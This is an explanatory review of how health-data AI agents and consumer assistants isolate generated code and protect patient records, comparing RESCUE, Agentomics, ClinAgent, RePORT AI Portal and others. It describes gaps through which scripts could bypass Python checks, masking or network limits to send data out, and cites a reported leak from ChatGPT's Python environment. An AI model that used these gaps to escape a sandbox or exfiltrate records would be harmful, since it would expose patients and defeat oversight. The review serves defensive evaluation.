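Patients and hospitals usually can't inspect an agent's sandbox, so they must rely on what its builder publishes. Six questions help compare systems: where the model runs, what isolates the code, what network access remains, what data the code can reach, how the builder checks scripts, and how the builder checks results. Most descriptions leave some of these unanswered. In the tables below, "not stated" means that the cited descriptions give no answer, though the control may still exist.

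### RESCUE at Boston Children's Hospital

*RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a multi-agent system that searches a children's hospital's records for patients who may have an undiagnosed genetic disease and would benefit from genome sequencing. The hospital's data warehouse covers about 5 million patients and includes clinicians' notes, so the agents can access far more data than an agent that serves one patient.

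Four agents work in a fixed order. The first sorts the hospital's diagnosis and test codes by what they indicate about genetic disease. The second trains a statistical model on past patients, and the third uses that model to rank current patients. The last agent reads up to ten notes per candidate to judge whether sequencing is medically necessary and whether the patient has already had it.

Each agent is a customised version of Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line programming agent. All requests to the language model go through an internal, HIPAA-compliant connection to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service. The team switched off web browsing so that an agent couldn't put patient details into a search query. It also switched off tracing, which records an agent's steps and could copy patient data into the recordings.

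Liu and colleagues say that with these measures, no protected health information leaves the institution's firewall. But removing the browsing tool doesn't stop a generated script from opening its own connection if the machine has internet access. Their account of the methods doesn't mention blocking scripts from the network. Codex can run commands in a sandbox, but they don't say whether their customised version does. They refer readers to a public code repository for detailed settings. The records are on Snowflake, a cloud data platform, so the "firewall" is probably a boundary set by contracts and network rules, not the hospital's own building.

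The agents have validated Python templates for training the model and applying it to patients, which leaves less room for silent errors. One step is riskier because the agent receives a published paper and has to implement its screening rules as faithfully as possible. Users can also have another agent, called "Vibe Coding", edit the configuration file, which contains settings such as the screening date. A wrong date could change the list of patients without causing an error.

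The team tested RESCUE on past records, with a screening date at the end of 2021. Of the patients whom both the statistical model and the published rules flagged, 26.5% later had a genetic work-up, compared with 3.6% of a low-scoring group that the rules didn't flag. A language model helped determine who had a work-up by reading the later notes, so the figures depend partly on its accuracy.

A genetic counsellor also reviewed 15 patients from each group without knowing which group they came from. The agent could find no later work-up for any of them. In the flagged group, 13 patients met the criteria for testing, but one already had a test order that the review agent had missed. That left 12 of 15 (80%) worth contacting, though with so few patients the true share could plausibly be from 55% to 93%.

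### Agentomics

*Agentomics* (Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that builds prediction models from biomedical data. The agent set a new best result on 11 of 20 benchmark datasets about proteins, drugs and gene regulation. These weren't hospital records, but Martinek and colleagues also intend the system for sensitive data.

The agent works in a Docker container with read-only access to the user's folders, so a faulty script can't damage files outside the container. Users can run a language model on their own computer, which keeps the script output there too. If they use a hosted model, its provider receives that output, up to 5,000 characters each time the agent uses a tool. The limit is meant to avoid overloading the model, and 5,000 characters could still hold about 200 days of watch readings, at 24 characters per daily row.

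The agent can run any shell command and install packages, which helps when a task needs an unusual library. However, installing a package normally requires a connection to a package server, and the paper's short security section doesn't mention network limits. Read-only folders prevent changes to the data but don't prevent a script from copying it elsewhere. A hospital using this design could install the packages it is likely to need in advance, then run the container without a network.

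Agentomics has unusually thorough checks on the analysis. An ordinary program has to approve the agent's work before the next step can begin:

- After the agent divides the data into training and validation sets, the program confirms that no sample appears in both. Otherwise, the model could score well by remembering examples it had already seen.
- The program runs the training script again on a different part of the data and confirms that it produces the same kinds of files.
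- It runs the prediction script and confirms that every sample gets a prediction in the right format.
- It calculates the accuracy figures itself, instead of accepting the figures that the agent reports.

If a check fails, the agent receives the error and tries again. The agents never have access to the final test data, so they can't adjust a model to fit it. A health agent's orchestrator could use some of the same methods, such as running a sleep script on a different month's data to see whether it still works. These checks can't detect when an agent misunderstands what a column means.

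### ClinAgent

ClinAgent, which Yan developed for clinical trial programmers, connects to a programming agent the user already has, such as Claude Code or Cursor, rather than including its own language model. It gives that agent tools for reading trial data, running programs in the statistics package SAS and checking the results.

Several components control what passes between the agent and the data. One logs every tool call, another masks identifying details before the data reaches the agent, a third checks what the user's role permits, and a fourth sends only the data the task needs.

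ClinAgent also uses fixed rules where a model's judgment might vary. It classifies SAS log messages with more than 50 text patterns. One pattern flags a warning that a program used a variable before giving it a value, a kind of mistake that an agent could overlook if it looked only at the finished table.

ClinAgent's main weakness is that it controls only its own tools. Programming agents can usually open files and run commands directly, and data they read that way would bypass the masking and the log. An organisation that uses ClinAgent therefore has to block the agent's direct access to the trial data. Yan's description of the design doesn't specify a sandbox for the SAS programs.

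Yan tested ClinAgent with 102,109 rows of synthetic data based on a real heart disease trial. The log checker found the one error and all seven warnings with no false alarms, but Yan cautions that the sample was small. Yan describes the logging, masking and access features as "design enablers" that each organisation must formally validate in its own setting.

### The RePORT AI Portal sandbox

RePORT AI Portal has an agent that writes Python to analyse research study data. Its sandbox documentation, *Sandbox*, is unusual because it lists both what the sandbox protects against and what it doesn't.

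| Meant to prevent | Not meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Reading the service's access keys | Attacks by someone who already has command-line access to the computer |
| Reading raw study data, or any data outside the set with identifying details removed | Malicious code in trusted libraries such as pandas |
| Writing files outside the output folder | Side-channel attacks on the same computer |
| Using up the computer's memory, processor time or processes | Users seeing the contents of their own data |
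| Sending data over the network | |
| Escaping the Python restrictions by a new method | |

The sandbox has two layers. One is a separate process that starts without the access keys and has resource limits, including defaults of 300 seconds of running time and 512 megabytes of memory. The other is a set of checks on the Python code inside that process, which allow only listed imports and restrict which files a script can open.

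The documentation's claim that either layer alone would block the main threat seems too optimistic. The separate process keeps the keys away from the script, but only the Python checks stop the script from reading the user's other files or connecting to the internet. If a script escaped those checks, as happened with the smolagents library, it could probably send data out. The developers plan to add a system call filter that would block network access more reliably and an optional Docker version for projects that need stronger protection.

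The portal's limits on memory and processes work on Linux, where the developers intend it to run, but have almost no effect on macOS, where they develop it. A researcher who analysed real data on a Mac would have weaker protection.

Another gap appears when a user repeats an analysis. A helper program checks the saved script against the allowlist again, then runs it in the user's own Python process, outside the sandbox. A script that bypassed the Python checks would then have all the user's permissions.

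An administrator can adjust the sandbox's time and memory limits in a settings file, but changing the list of permitted libraries requires a reviewed code change. Automated tests on Linux check that scripts can't read the keys, write outside their folder or exceed the limits.

### The research systems compared

The table adds two systems from earlier sections: MedCP, as described by Bellucci and colleagues, and the Personal Health Agent, as described by Heydari and colleagues.

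| System | Where the model runs | What isolates the code | Remaining network access | Reachable data | Checks on scripts | Checks on results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESCUE | Azure OpenAI, through an internal connection | Not stated | Web browsing off; limits on scripts not stated | Records and notes of about 5 million patients | Validated templates for some steps | Chart review of 30 patients in the study |
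| Agentomics | Hosted or local, as the user chooses | Docker container with read-only folders | Package installation; other access not stated | The dataset the user supplies, except the test data | Syntax check and trial runs | A program recalculates the accuracy figures |
| ClinAgent | Depends on the user's agent | Not stated | Not stated | Trial data, with identifying details masked | Fixed rules for SAS logs | Comparison with the trial's specification |
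| RePORT AI Portal | Not stated | Separate process with Python restrictions | None intended, but only the Python checks block it | Study data with identifying details removed | Allowlist of imports and other code checks | Limits on output size and file location |
| MedCP | Through the university's gateway | Not stated for generated Python | Model traffic stays in the university's network; limits on Python not stated | De-identified records of more than 6 million patients | Filter for commands that change data | Expert supervision |
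| Personal Health Agent | Google's Gemini models; location not stated | A sandbox of unstated type | Web search; the sandbox's own access not stated | One user's watch data and blood tests | Written plan, and retries after a crash | The model reviews its draft reply |

The most common precaution in these systems is to limit what an outside company can receive. RESCUE and MedCP send requests through a connection the institution controls, and Agentomics can use a local model. ClinAgent masks identifying details, while MedCP and RePORT AI Portal use data from which those details have already been removed. Checks on scripts are also common, ranging from a simple syntax check in Agentomics to detailed restrictions on Python in RePORT AI Portal.

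Strong isolation is much rarer. The strongest isolation named in any of these descriptions is an ordinary Docker container. None mentions gVisor, a virtual machine, or a sandbox without a network connection.

The descriptions also don't mention automatic checks for small counts. RESCUE doesn't need them, because clinicians have to know which patients to contact. They would matter more for MedCP if its users began sharing tables outside the university.

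### Health records in consumer assistants

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all let users connect health records to an AI assistant. The companies' pages mostly cover consent, training, advertising and deletion, with little about how any generated code runs.

Of the four, only Google mentions generated code in its cited pages. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* describes a data science agent that fetches and analyses data such as sleep and workouts, writing code "as needed". Google's *Get a fuller picture with Fitbit's personal health coach* adds that the coach can use linked medical records, for example to summarise a user's cholesterol results. The passages don't specify what kind of sandbox the code runs in or whether the code can read those medical records.

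ChatGPT and Claude can run Python, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages on connected health records don't state whether those records can enter the environment where the code runs. In a demonstration by Check Point Research, lab results that a user had uploaded leaked from ChatGPT's Python environment.

| Product | Code run on connected records | Separation from other chats | Use for training | Deletion |
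|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health in ChatGPT | Not stated | None by default | Synced records no; conversations that use them depend on the user's settings | Synced records within 30 days of disconnecting; conversations when the user deletes them |
| Claude with HealthEx | Not stated | Memory designed not to reuse sensitive health data | Conversations no | The user can withdraw consent; time limit for deletion not stated |
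| Google's health coach | Yes, as needed, on data such as sleep and workouts | Not stated | Not stated | The user controls deletion |
| Copilot Health | Not stated | Yes | No | The user can delete data |

"Isolated" can mean something different in these products. In *Introducing Copilot Health*, Microsoft promises that health conversations and data are isolated from the general Copilot assistant. This keeps a diagnosis out of an unrelated chat, but we can't tell from this promise what a running script could reach.

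### How ChatGPT's promises changed

OpenAI began with a similar separation. Its *What is ChatGPT Health?* describes a separate space whose records, conversations and memories never passed into the user's other chats. OpenAI later replaced this with a design in which any chat can use the records (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, published 23 July 2026). It had found that more than 70% of health conversations among people with access took place outside the separate space.

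The change makes the assistant more convenient, since it can remember a food allergy when the user asks for a restaurant, but it also makes private records and text from outsiders more likely to appear in the same conversation. OpenAI says it checks that any sharing through another connected service matches the user's request, and may ask the user to confirm sensitive actions. It also runs tests in which people try to defeat these checks, but the launch post doesn't include the results.

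At launch, ChatGPT asked for permission by default before using connected records. In September, new connections began to follow the user's general setting for connected services, which allows "low-risk actions" unless the user changes it.

OpenAI also changed its promise about training. In July, it said it would not train its models on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's settings, and its help page still included this promise in early November. But OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on 19 November, allows the company to use these conversations to improve its models, depending on the user's settings. The synced records themselves remain excluded, but this offers limited protection because a conversation about a blood test usually contains the result. According to the current version of OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, users can prevent their conversations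 from being used this way by turning off "Improve the model for everyone".

A user who connected her records in July would therefore have to follow later policy changes to know how OpenAI may use those records. A company can change a policy much more easily than it can retrieve data it has already used for training, so a builder who relies on such a policy should get its terms in a contract.

### Claude's connections to health records

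Anthropic offers several connections to paying subscribers in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude with iOS apps*, Claude can read Apple Health data, such as sleep, heart rate and workouts, but can't change it. The user chooses which types of data to share.

Claude gets medical records through a separate company, HealthEx. Anthropic's *Using the HealthEx Connector in Claude* describes an identity check with a government document, after which the user consents to access for up to a year and can withdraw that consent at any time. Claude then requests only the records it needs to answer a question. If the conversation involves HealthEx data, the user must also consent to each of the other connected services, which reduces the risk that Claude accidentally passes a diagnosis to one of them.

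Anthropic's *HealthEx* page lists nine fixed tools, including tools for lab results, medicines and allergies. Their names suggest that Claude can request one category at a time, although another tool searches all the data. Anthropic warns that it doesn't control which tools outside developers offer and can't verify that those tools will work as intended or stay the same. A builder who uses a similar service should test it again whenever its tools change.

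Anthropic promises never to train its models on conversations that use HealthEx, but its *Consumer Health Data Privacy Policy* allows it to use aggregated health data to develop and improve its services. The two statements are compatible, though a user who reads only the first might expect Anthropic to make no further use of the data.

TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Health Preview Raises Privacy and HIPAA Questions* reports that Microsoft also uses HealthEx. OpenAI's earlier design obtained records through the company b.well. These intermediaries handle records for many people, so a review of the assistant alone would miss part of the risk.

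### Which rules the builders cite

Builders mostly cite general rules on health data and research. RESCUE had approval from the hospital's research ethics board and uses a HIPAA-compliant connection to its model. MedCP's records meet HIPAA's "Safe Harbor" standard for removing identifying details. Yan designed ClinAgent's logging and access controls to fit the quality rules for clinical trials, but leaves formal compliance to the organisation that uses the system.

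The consumer products follow different rules. OpenAI says that Health in ChatGPT isn't intended for clinical use and doesn't come with a business associate agreement. A doctor who wants to use ChatGPT with patients' records therefore needs one of OpenAI's separate healthcare products. OpenAI's privacy notice refers to consumer health data laws in Washington and Nevada, and Anthropic's policy addresses Washington and states with comparable laws.

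A product can meet these requirements and still have a weak sandbox. A business associate agreement, for example, doesn't determine whether a script runs in a virtual machine or an ordinary process. Before release, a builder should also check current guidance on AI agents from NIST, the software security organisation OWASP, and relevant health authorities, such as NHS England or the US Food and Drug Administration.

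### How much outsiders have verified

Almost all of this information comes from the organisations that built the systems. The research papers mainly test whether the agents do useful work. RESCUE's chart review, for example, evaluates its choice of patients but doesn't test whether a script could send their records out. The RePORT AI Portal developers do test their containment, using tests they wrote themselves.

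There is also little outside evidence about the consumer products' accuracy. TechRepublic notes that Microsoft describes internal safety tests and advice from physicians but has not published external, peer-reviewed evidence that Copilot Health is accurate or improves patients' health. OpenAI reports that physicians tested Health in ChatGPT extensively before release, but this is also the company's own account.

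Developers can describe their systems incorrectly even when they are sincere. AWS advertised "complete isolation" for a sandbox that still resolved public domain names, a gap that outside researchers found. RESCUE, Agentomics and the Personal Health Agent are easier to examine than the consumer products because their developers have published code. A hospital considering a closed product can ask the supplier for written answers to the six questions, containment test results and permission to run its own tests with invented patients.
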